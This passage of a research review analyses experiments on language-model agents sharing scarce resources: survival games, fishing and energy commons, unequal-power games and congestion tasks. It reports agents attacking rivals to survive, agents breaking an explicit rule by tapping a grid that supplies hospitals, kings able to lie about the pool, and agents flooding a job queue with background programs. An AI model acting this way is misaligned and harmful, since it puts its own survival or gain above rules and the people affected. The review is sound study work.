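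In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and nothing to gather. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. One agent announced its attack with the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." The other five models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku) never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

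When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate dropped to 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 50%. Replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate" made little difference in preliminary tests.

The results are too weak to support Masumori and Ikegami's view that the attacks are evidence of a genuine survival instinct. They do not give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported averages and standard deviations also fit six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. They also suggest that larger models are more aggressive, which is doubtful because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet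 4 never attacked.

The test also does not measure the effect of scarcity, because it had no matching condition with plenty of energy. In a separate simulation with energy sources and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, but the study reports no attack rate to compare with the 83.3%. That simulation also differed from the test in length and number of agents.

### Fewer attacks under greater scarcity

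Two later experiments varied scarcity, and neither found the pattern from Gathering. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) placed 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, on a small grid with a fixed supply of food. He varied how much food each agent needed per turn to survive. The last column of the table shows his attack counts divided by the number of turns.

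| Food needed per turn | Attacks | Turns played | Agents alive at the end | Attacks per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 | 60 | 3 | 1.27 |
| 2 (second run) | 85 | 60 | 4 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 63 | 60 | 2 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 61 | 60 | 2 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 39 | 58 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 19 | 20 | 1 | 0.95 |

The number of attacks fell by about three-quarters as survival became harder, mostly because agents died early, leaving fewer attackers and fewer targets. Attacks fell from about one in eight actions at the lowest food requirement to about one in eleven at the highest. Hunger did not make these agents noticeably more aggressive, but the drop in total attacks overstates any decline in their aggression. Even the direction of the small change in attack rate is uncertain, because most settings were run only once.

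*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a larger world that starts with 20 agents, which can take energy from one another, reproduce and leave written notes. The agents used a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers ran each condition five times. Another language model read the logs and labelled acts of aggression. With abundant food, it found 0.093 acts per agent. This was more than in every condition with scarce food except the one in which agents could not read each other's notes, which had 0.12.

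The agents with abundant food also had a longer memory, which could have affected their behaviour. But aggression was lower among agents with the same memory and scarce food, so memory alone does not explain the difference. The distribution of food might explain it, because food was spread evenly in the abundant world and concentrated in patches in the scarce ones. Aggression was rare everywhere, and a count per agent again does not account for how often the agents met.

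### What an attack gains and costs

These results are less contradictory than they look, because the effect of scarcity on the value of an attack varies. Suppose an agent can collect at most 20 apples while a hit keeps its rival away, and that the two would otherwise split the supply evenly.

| Apples available while the rival is away | Collected if the rival stays | Collected alone | Gain from the attack |
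|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The gain rises as apples become scarcer, then falls when there is little left to monopolise. If an attacker loses the equivalent of three apples by attacking, it makes a net gain only in the three middle rows. If it loses seven, it makes a net gain only when there are 20 apples, and if it loses nothing, it gains in every row except the first.

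In Gathering, an attack mainly takes time that the agent could have spent collecting apples. The agent gives up less by attacking when apples are rare, so an attack can still be worthwhile even if the gain is small. In Pasichnyk's world, an attack always uses up one token, a second resource that agents must gather, and his description of the action mentions damage to the victim but no food for the attacker. In the Sugarscape-style trials, the attacker takes the victim's energy, so it gains from killing even when there is nothing else to compete for. An agent close to death may also value one more unit of energy far more than usual. Whether a study finds that scarcity raises or lowers aggression therefore depends partly on what its designer made attackers give up and gain.

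The designer also decides whether agents can attack and what else they can do. In another of Pasichnyk's experiments, agents that needed little food and could reproduce and send messages never attacked. This was a single, shorter run on a smaller grid, so it cannot show which change mattered. An agent's assigned role can also matter. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes an agent whose prompt emphasised its own survival and reproduction but did not tell it to attack others of its type. When resources were scarce, the agent reasoned that another of its type was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it unprovoked.

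Scarcity can lead to harm even when agents have no way to attack each other. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, ran 570 simulations across 11 models. In each simulation, four agents needed power to survive and could draw on a shared battery or break an explicit rule by tapping a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Scarcity substantially increased rule-breaking in nearly half the models, while others almost never broke the rule and some broke it often even when they had enough power. In the scarcest setting, sharing the battery equally would have kept all four agents alive. The victims were people, so these acts do not count as disputes between agents.

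## Language-model agents drawing on a renewable stock

Agents that share a resource can ruin it without attacking one another. In a study by Perolat and colleagues, learning agents stripped their apple patches before they learned to fight. Researchers who give language-model agents a similar stock usually leave out any means of attack and often let the agents talk. They then test whether a group can work out how much it can safely take, agree on a limit and keep to it.

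### A lake with 100 tons of fish

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which several later studies have repeated or adapted. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake for up to 12 months. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, the most it can hold. Each month, every agent privately chooses how many tons to catch. All the catches happen at the same time, and every agent then sees what each of the others took. The agents then discuss whatever they like. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can catch anything again. In two other versions, the agents are shepherds who share a pasture or factory owners who pollute a river, and the arithmetic is the same.

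If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the group can repeat this catch indefinitely. If each catches 15 tons, 25 tons remain and regrow to only 50. The next month the agents try to catch 75 tons again and empty the lake. Each has then caught 25 tons in total, whereas at 10 tons a month each would have caught 120 over the year. Saving part of a budget that does not regrow would not increase the total in this way.

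An agent can still gain by cheating. Suppose one agent catches 20 tons in a month when the other four catch 10 each. The lake then holds 40 tons, which double to 80. To bring it back to 100, the group must leave 50 tons in the water, so each agent can catch only 6 tons the next month. Over the two months, the cheat catches 26 tons and the others 16 each, compared with 20 each if nobody had cheated. The cheat gains 6 tons because the others also reduce their catch to restore the stock. This is a social dilemma like the earlier fishing example, except that part of the damage carries over to the next month.

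### Results from 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each of the three versions five times per model. The table shows the main results for models that kept the stock from collapsing for the full 12 months in at least one run.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
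| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |

The other eight models in the main results never lasted the year, and averaged less than two months. With four of them (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Haiku), every run lasted one month with a total catch of exactly 100 tons, which means the agents emptied the lake in the first month.

All of these models are now old. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version with three runs per set-up and found the same divide between large and small models. They also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o mini in one group, and found that the stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave similarly. In a second replication, *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio et al. (2026) found that a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters sustained the stock, which contradicts the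 idea that only the largest models can. They attribute this to better model design and training.

Discussion reduced overuse, which Piatti and colleagues measure as the share of harvest decisions that exceed the sustainable level. When they removed discussion for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, overuse rose by 22% (21% in their introduction). In most conversations, the agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainable level. More than half of what they wrote was negotiation, and only about 1% was excuses or punishment. Agents that had caught too much usually avoided the subject.

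Agreements were less secure when a new agent arrived. In one test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined, which was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The number of runs that lasted the year fell from eight to five out of 15, which could easily be chance. The average catch per agent fell from 66 to 35 units, which is harder to attribute to chance. In one run the newcomer overfished at first, then cut its catch after the others talked to it.

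### Working out the limit

Piatti and colleagues suspected that most models failed because they could not foresee the effects of taking too much. They wrote four tests of 150 questions each and compared the models' scores with how long their stocks survived. In the test of beliefs about others, a model had to estimate what the other agents would take and calculate the sustainable catch. Scores on this test accounted for 82% of the variation in survival time between models, compared with 76% when the question stated that everyone would take the same amount. The test in which a model chose a sustainable catch alone accounted for the most variation, 92%, although no model chose one more than 30% of the time.

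These associations are strong, but a model that does better on one of these tests probably does better on the others too. With so few models, the difference between 82% and 76% is too small to show that beliefs about others matter more than plain arithmetic.

Changing only the prompt gives better evidence, because the model stays the same. Moral philosophers use the term "universalization" for judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues added a line to each agent's memory warning that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, groups survived four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units.

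That line combines a moral idea with a calculated number. Silverio et al. confirmed that it helps, but attribute most of the benefit to the number. When they tried other kinds of social reasoning, prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. The line therefore probably helped by giving many agents a limit they hadn't worked out, rather than by making them less greedy.

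The number could also help because every agent receives the same one, so each can expect the others to aim for it. Giving it to only one of the five agents would help to separate this effect from any benefit from the arithmetic. If the benefit came only from the arithmetic, that agent would hold back as much as it does when all five have the number.

### A reserve that selfish agents had reason to keep

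GovSim has no version with more fish than the agents could want, so it cannot show whether agents deplete a stock only when it is scarce. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) adds that comparison. Four copies of a model play households that generate electricity by day and need it at night. Each has its own battery, and all can draw on a shared reserve that holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts half full. They cannot communicate or see what the others take. Their instructions are to keep their own electricity supply going throughout the run. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use of the reserve can reduce its future capacity, but no instruction to preserve it.

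If the reserve holds S and its capacity is K, it regrows each day by

r × S × (1 − S/K)

where r is the regeneration rate. Regrowth is zero when the reserve is empty or full and greatest when it is half full. With K = 60, the greatest regrowth is therefore 15r. After using their own electricity, the four agents together still need 11 kWh a night. The researchers changed only r, so that the greatest regrowth ranged from more than the agents needed to less.

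They measured depletion with a "reserve gap", the average shortfall below the half-full level as a fraction of that level. The half-full level falls as wear lowers the reserve's capacity. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half full, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty. Each figure in the table is the average of ten runs of 24 rounds.

| Greatest regrowth per round (kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
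|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy until their needs exceeded its maximum regrowth, then depleted it. In the scarcest condition, the agents practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. The first row shows that the prompt does not make agents drain every reserve they are given. But that result is not evidence of restraint, because agents that met their needs each night without considering the future would have produced it too.

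By the regrowth formula, such thoughtless agents in the last row would empty the reserve in the tenth round. The real groups first emptied it in round 14 on average with Grok, 17 with Gemini and 20 with GPT, so they held back or contributed somewhat, but too little to keep it from running out.

The agents could have avoided depleting the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a social planner would do, a single decision-maker who sets the same policy for all four agents and counts all their losses. With the same actions available, the planner had a reserve gap of zero in every condition. The researchers also calculated what happens when each agent pursues only its own interest, which depends on how much weight it gives later rounds. If each round counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, self-interested agents also keep the reserve healthy. At 0.90 they run it down, with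 gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce conditions. The real groups' gaps correspond to weights between about 0.90 and 0.92.

This weight plays the same role as w in the earlier repeated game. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers, and that selfishness alone does not explain the outcome. They add that poor planning, a partial understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern. Another possibility is that the agents expected a short run. They did not know how long a run would last, and a 0.90 chance of another round means an expected length of ten rounds. An agent that guessed about that length might have been right, given its own goals, to draw more now.

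The benchmark calculations are also limited because they consider only fixed-fraction policies, such as always requesting the same share of what an agent needs, and only approximate the selfish equilibrium. The damage to supply was modest. In the scarcest condition, the agents needed a total of 264 kWh beyond their own generation over a whole run, and had to buy between 17 and 40 kWh of that from the grid. But almost all of those purchases came in the second half of the run, and by the end the reserve was empty or nearly so.

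Raising the reasoning effort in the scarcest condition helped only Gemini, whose gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. The gaps for GPT and Grok did not change significantly.

### When one agent can take the rest

In the experiments described so far, every agent has the same rights, which is unusual for a real resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests unequal rights by adapting a laboratory game in which James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker gave one person more power than the others. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and whatever is left after each round doubles, up to a limit of $120. In the equal version, each agent may take up to $30 a round. In the boss version, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the king version, the last agent may also take everything that is left. In a fourth version, the king tells the others the size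 of the pool and may lie about it.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| o3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| o4-mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

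The table shows how many runs lasted all 12 rounds. Across all 11 models Borah tested, the survival rate fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie.

Borah's results with equal agents, in the first column, don't show that newer models could sustain GovSim's lake, although they look much better than GovSim's results. The temptation to take more is much weaker in Borah's game. His agents earn a third of what they take plus a quarter of what remains in the pool, so an agent that takes $3 gains 1 point but immediately loses 0.75 of a point from its share of the remainder, a net gain of only 0.25. In GovSim, fish left in the lake earn an agent nothing that month.

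As king, GPT-4o mini took 96% of what the other agents had left, and every run ended after one round. The four agents together earned 42 points on average. In the equal version of the game, groups of the same model earned 1,032 points, or 258 per agent. The king therefore earned far less than it would have as an ordinary member of a group that held back.

GPT-4o mini also had the relevant skills. Borah tested six models on the separate steps of the decision, and GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions. All six scored at least 92% when asked to choose between taking everything at once and a sustainable plan that yielded more over several rounds. Evidently, a model that answers such a question correctly may still not act on the answer when it is playing a king.

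In the runs that lasted, kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little until the final round, then took a large share. A king that understood the game would be expected to do this, since the agents knew how many rounds remained. It did not cause the collapse in earlier rounds that theory predicts when players know which round is last, perhaps because the king could do the most to protect the pool and gained from doing so.

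Borah reports that stocks lasted less time when kings and bosses took more, with a correlation of −0.93 across the six models. Part of this correlation follows from the setup, because whatever the king takes comes directly out of the stock.

### Hundreds of agents

An agent that overuses a stock bears some of the damage itself, but its share of that damage shrinks as the group grows. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups of up to 256. To make this practical, they asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program, and ran the programs against each other for 20 rounds instead of querying a model in every round. The agents could not communicate and saw only how many others had held back in the previous round.

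In one shared-resource game, a restrained agent takes half of an equal share of the stock and an intensive agent takes all of its share. If everyone is restrained, the stock returns to full size each round. With one intensive agent, it regrows to 84% of full size in a group of four and 99% in a group of 64. The intensive agent doubles its harvest in both cases, but it loses little from the reduced stock in the larger group.

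Half of the strategies came from prompts that asked the model to be selfish, or something similar, and half from prompts that asked it to favour the group. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and one of these attitudes, and who tended to copy users whose agents earned more. They scored outcomes from 0% for the lowest possible total reward to 100% for the highest. In groups of four, the score settled at 91%, and 56% of users favoured the group. In groups of 64, the score was 15%, and 19% of users favoured the group.

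This could happen without anyone misunderstanding the resource. The selfish agents were doing what their users had asked, and other users copied them because it worked. The result supports Reid and colleagues' doubt about voluntary restraint, at least for large groups of strangers. However, it depends on users watching each other's earnings and switching freely, and Willis and colleagues present it as an indication of risk, not a forecast.

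When no users were selfish and every strategy favoured the group, group size mattered less for some models. Strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini scored well at all sizes, but those written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached only 50% in groups of 64.

### Why stocks collapse

The simplest explanation is that agents fail to calculate how much they can take without depleting the stock. This fits the small models of 2024 well, since they emptied the lake in the first month and giving them that figure helped more than appealing to ethics. It does not explain GPT-4o mini's behaviour as a king, and it explains the behaviour of GPT and Grok in the energy study only if more reasoning did not correct their misunderstanding.

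Some collapses may happen because agents understand the stock but misjudge what others will do. The effect of discussion in GovSim is some evidence for this, since talking lets agents learn each other's plans, although it also lets one agent correct another's arithmetic. In the energy study, the agents had no information about each other's use, so they may have expected the others to save enough for everyone, or to save nothing. But bosses and kings see all the other choices before making their own, and many of them still destroyed the pool in the first few rounds, which bad guesses about the others' current choices cannot explain.

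The remaining explanation is that agents are unwilling to hold back. This fits Willis and colleagues' large groups, where selfish strategies spread because holding back would not have served the agents. But GPT-4o mini's king lost because of its own greed, and the households in the energy study would have kept the reserve if they had been selfish but patient. Holding back would have served these agents, so their failure to do so suggests a poor grasp of their own interests more than unwillingness.

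No single explanation covers all the cases. Failure to calculate is the best-supported explanation for older, weaker models, while incentives are enough to explain the collapse in large groups whose members imitate success. The cause in the energy study is still unclear. Running that study with a single household would help identify it, because the household would have nobody else to anticipate and would receive all the benefit of saving. If it still emptied the reserve, the cause would have to be poor calculation or impatience.

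### Ostrom's conditions

Ostrom, a political economist, showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that communities can sustain a common resource when users monitor each other, penalties start small and rise with repeated offences, users help make the rules, and governance operates at more than one level.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues came closest to testing these conditions with language models in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, presented at a conference in May 2026. Their agents fish from a shared stock and must eat a fixed amount each round. Nobody tells them how their effort affects long-run results, so they must learn from experience. They see how some of the others are doing and can punish one of them at a loss to themselves. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a rule in plain language and the group votes on which to adopt.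 A run ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if the stock collapses or any agent starves.

The researchers then tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B with parts of this arrangement removed. Without either the vote or the chance to learn from others' success, groups lasted 16 rounds on average. They lasted 18 with only learning from others and 27 with only the vote. Groups that began with selfish attitudes did especially well with only the vote, lasting 38 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents in such groups, when they can learn from others, may imitate whoever has earned most in the short term, which could well be whoever has overfished. A shared rule did not guarantee that a group would last, since with only the vote GPT-4o groups lasted 17 rounds, against 32 for the other two models.

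Survival is an ambiguous measure here because a group can also fail by being too cautious. When fish regrew quickly, some groups that began with altruistic attitudes caught so little that an agent starved.

The evidence on punishment is more limited. In a preliminary simulation with simple rule-following programs, cooperation declined quickly once the researchers switched punishment off. They did not repeat that test with language models, which could punish in every run.

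The other experiments omitted most of Ostrom's conditions.

| Experiment | What agents see of others' use | Penalties | Say in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim | Every agent's catch | Words only | Discussion, but no binding decision |
| Energy reserve | Nothing | None | None |
| Bosses and kings | The boss or king sees the others' choices first | None | None |
| Hundreds of agents | How many held back in the last round | None | None |
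| Learning norms | Results of some other agents | A penalty, at a cost to the punisher | A vote each round |

None of these studies tested penalties that rise with repeated offences, or several levels of governance. Their collapses are therefore weak evidence against the idea that language-model agents could manage a commons under rules like those Ostrom described. They are better evidence of what to expect when several users' agents share a resource and nobody has set up such rules. In GovSim, for example, the four established agents could see exactly how much a newcomer took but had no way to restrain it except by asking.

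## Agents requesting a service with fixed capacity

Many shared services, such as charging stations, wireless channels and job queues, have the same capacity in every round, however heavily agents used them in the last one. In a fishing ground, by contrast, overuse leaves less to catch the next month. Any capacity that agents don't use in a round is lost, and too many requests at once overload the service, so the agents' problem is deciding when to make their requests.

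### A bar in Santa Fe

The economist Brian Arthur described this problem in 1994 using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes N people who decide independently each week whether to go, and can only guess from past attendance how full the bar will be. Those who go enjoy it if attendance stays below a limit, and regret it otherwise. A forecast that everyone shares cannot be right, because if everyone expects an empty bar, they all go and fill it, and if everyone expects a crowd, nobody goes.

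In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced the minority game, in which agents repeatedly choose between two options and those in the smaller group win. In such games, simple programs that learn from past rounds can keep the number of agents choosing an option close to its capacity if their strategies differ enough.

### How often independent requests overload a service

Suppose a service has room for C requests per round and each of N agents makes a request with probability C/N, independently of the others. The number of requests then averages C but varies from round to round.

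When three agents share a service that has room for one, each requests it with probability 1/3. The chance that nobody requests it is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the chance that exactly one agent does is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27. The chance of an overload is the remaining 7/27, or 25.9%. With four agents and room for two, each requests the service with probability 1/2. The chance that exactly three request it is 4/16 and the chance that all four do is 1/16, so the service is overloaded in 5/16 of rounds, or 31.25%.

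If the agents' choices are perfectly correlated, either all of them request or none do. The chance of an overload is then the chance that any one agent requests, which is 33.3% in the first case and 50% in the second. In the first case, correlation raises the overload rate from 25.9% to 33.3%, but most of the damage comes from the service sitting idle more often. Three independent agents use the service exactly to capacity in 44% of rounds and leave it idle in 30%, while three perfectly correlated agents never use it exactly to capacity and leave it idle in 67%.

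Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a general formula for the variance of total demand, which measures how widely demand spreads around its average. If p is each agent's chance of requesting and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

Because ρ is multiplied by N − 1, even a weak correlation matters in a large group. Suppose 100 agents each request a service half the time, and the service has room for 60. If their requests are independent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 5 requests, and demand exceeds 60 in about 2% of rounds. A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation to 16.5, and demand then exceeds 60 in about a quarter of rounds if it roughly follows a bell curve.

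Negative correlation helps by reducing the variance in the number of requests. When ρ is −1/(N − 1), the variance is zero and the same number of agents request the service in every round. Agents that take turns achieve this, although their choices are completely predictable.

### Groups of three and four language-model agents

Mori and Johnson compared language-model agents with the coin-tossing benchmark. Their 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds each, with three or four agents and capacity for one or two. They told each agent the number of agents and the capacity, showed it recent attendance, and asked it to collect as many points as possible. An agent gained a point if it requested the service and there was no overload, or if it held back and there was an overload. Otherwise it lost a point.

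In groups of four agents sharing a service that could handle two, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the service in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by an independent coin toss, the expected rate would have been 31.25%.

The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the personalities they assigned to agents and in how they added randomness to decisions, and they give no confidence intervals. Personality alone had a large effect. When the service had room for one agent, groups of three larger models overloaded it in 25% of rounds if all were told to be cautious and in 89% if all were told to be optimistic. A different mix of personalities could therefore account for the whole 19-point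 gap between larger and smaller models.

Mori and Johnson suggest that models which reason alike make requests at the same moments. This cannot fully explain the 72.5% overload rate, because the larger models also made too many requests overall. At least three of the four agents must request in every overloaded round, so those rounds alone contribute at least about 2.2 requests per round when averaged over all rounds, which exceeds the capacity of two. Four agents that each requested independently about 74% of the time would have produced the same overload rate.

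The scoring gave agents a reason to request often. If the other three agents decide by tossing fair coins, an agent that requests has a 50% chance of winning, because it wins when at most one of the others also requests, while an agent that holds back wins only if all three request, a 12.5% chance. Requesting is therefore better, so four coin-tossers are not in equilibrium. If all four agents choose independently with the same probability, the equilibrium is to request about 65% of the time, which overloads the service in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did slightly better than selfish, independent players would, and the larger ones did worse. The 31.25% overload rate produced by coin-tossing is a sensible target for the service's operator, but there is little reason to expect it from agents trying to maximise their own points.

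The paper's subtitle misleadingly refers to tribalism. Mori and Johnson used a statistical method to sort 154 agents by behaviour into three clusters, which they labelled aggressive, conservative and opportunistic. The agents could not communicate and did not know who the others were, so the clusters are types of behaviour, not groups that acted together. The clusters also fit poorly with the headline figure of 72.5% overload. Of the 20 agents in the large-model runs with four agents, 19 fell into a cluster whose members requested during an overload in 20.6% of rounds on average. If these are the runs with 72.5% overload, the average agent in them must have done so in at least 54% of rounds.

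### Seven small models and five levels of sophistication

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used much smaller models of the kind that could run on a device without an internet connection. His seven agents used six old models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with GPT-2 used twice. A program gave each model a list of digits showing recent demand and read off the probabilities it assigned to the next digit, so the agents did not reason about the game in words. The total probability of the digits from 0 to C was the model's forecast of the chance that demand would stay within capacity. Each agent had a disposition, a number between 0 and 1 that determined how far it followed this forecast or did the opposite. A weighted coin toss then decided whether it made a request.

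Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | How the agents choose |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin tosses with probability C/N |
| 2 | Identical models, with dispositions that adapt to rewards |
| 3 | Different models, without adaptation |
| 4 | Different models, with adaptation |
| 5 | As level 4, and agents also join groups with similar dispositions |

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2, and ran the others 20 times at each capacity from one to six, with 500 rounds per run. When the service had room for less than about half the agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. With more room, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overload rate fell almost to zero. The crossover was near C/N = 0.5, and he found it again with 11 and 15 agents.

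Groups reduced overload when capacity was scarce and increased it when capacity was plentiful. With 15 agents, adding groups lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when C/N was 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points when C/N was 0.67. Johnson attributes this to the groups limiting how many agents move together. Seven agents usually split into two opposed groups of three and one agent on its own, so they could not all request the service at once.

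The title's claim about intelligence depends heavily on level 1, a formula that already contains C/N. The agents at the higher levels don't have access to the capacity or the number of other agents, although the program around them uses the capacity to interpret their forecasts. This difference in information alone can produce a crossover near 0.5. The table shows how often seven independent agents would overload a service if each tossed a coin weighted to C/N, and if each tossed a fair coin regardless of capacity.

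| Capacity | Overload with probability C/N | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Agents that toss fair coins do worse up to a capacity of three and better from four upwards, so they reproduce the crossover without any intelligence, learning or groups. Johnson's level 5 agents overloaded a service with a capacity of one in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for fair coins. He also reports that their average demand stayed around three or four when capacity was plentiful, close to the average of 3.5 for seven fair coins. The levels differ from one another, so his agents were not simply tossing fair coins, but the crossover is still better evidence that knowing the capacity helps than that intelligence does harm.

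Johnson also built the groups into the program by writing the rules for how agents accumulate loyalty to a group and defect from it. He says it is an open question whether agents on real devices would form similar groups by themselves. His experiment shows how such groups would affect demand if they existed.

Johnson's finding that some individuals benefit while the system fails depends on how he counts a win. As in the earlier study, an agent scores a point for holding back during an overload. With a capacity of one, agents at level 5 that tended to follow their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds. The service had room for its requests in only 8.5% of rounds, so at least nine-tenths of those wins came from holding back while other agents overloaded the service. An electric car that stays away from a busy charger still has an empty battery, so its owner would not count that as a win.

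Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run the same cheap software in every car. His results support the narrower advice to tell that software how many cars and chargers there are. He discloses that he co-founded an AI deployment consultancy, which he says did not fund the research.

### Do copies of a model choose alike?

In the experiments so far, agents could overload a service by asking too often or by asking at the same time. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) ruled out the first cause by making every agent choose one of two identical roads each day. The travel time on a road is 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of agents using it. If the agents split evenly, everyone takes 60 minutes, and if each picks a road by coin toss, the average is 60.8 minutes.

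Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two roads for 60 rounds. When they knew only their own past travel times, almost all of them changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth between the roads, and the average journey took 96 minutes. A daily message naming the road that had been less crowded the day before cut this to 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch, so the named road might become congested. The average rose to 95 minutes because about 96% of agents stayed on the other road.

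These agents were not being selfish, because when 47 agents are on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. The agents saw their own slow journeys every day but still had not corrected the mistake after 100 rounds. Most of the reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its choice.

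Claude Haiku and Gemini shifted in the same direction but did not settle on one road, and neither did GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning enabled. Twelve groups of 20 people who received the same messages stayed close to an even split between the roads. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, journeys averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 minutes for the people.

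Reasoning alike can help agents that need to make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of copies of the same model play a range of games once, without communicating. They told each copy that the other player was the same model. Many of the 13 models did well when both players gained by matching. But when both gained by choosing differently, several smaller open-weight models got close to the worst possible score. The two leading commercial models in the test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better at choosing differently, so the problem may shrink as models improve. The researchers did not test those two in larger groups because of the cost.

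Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples from less artificial tasks. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and will not all run on the same model.

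### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Anthropic also asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

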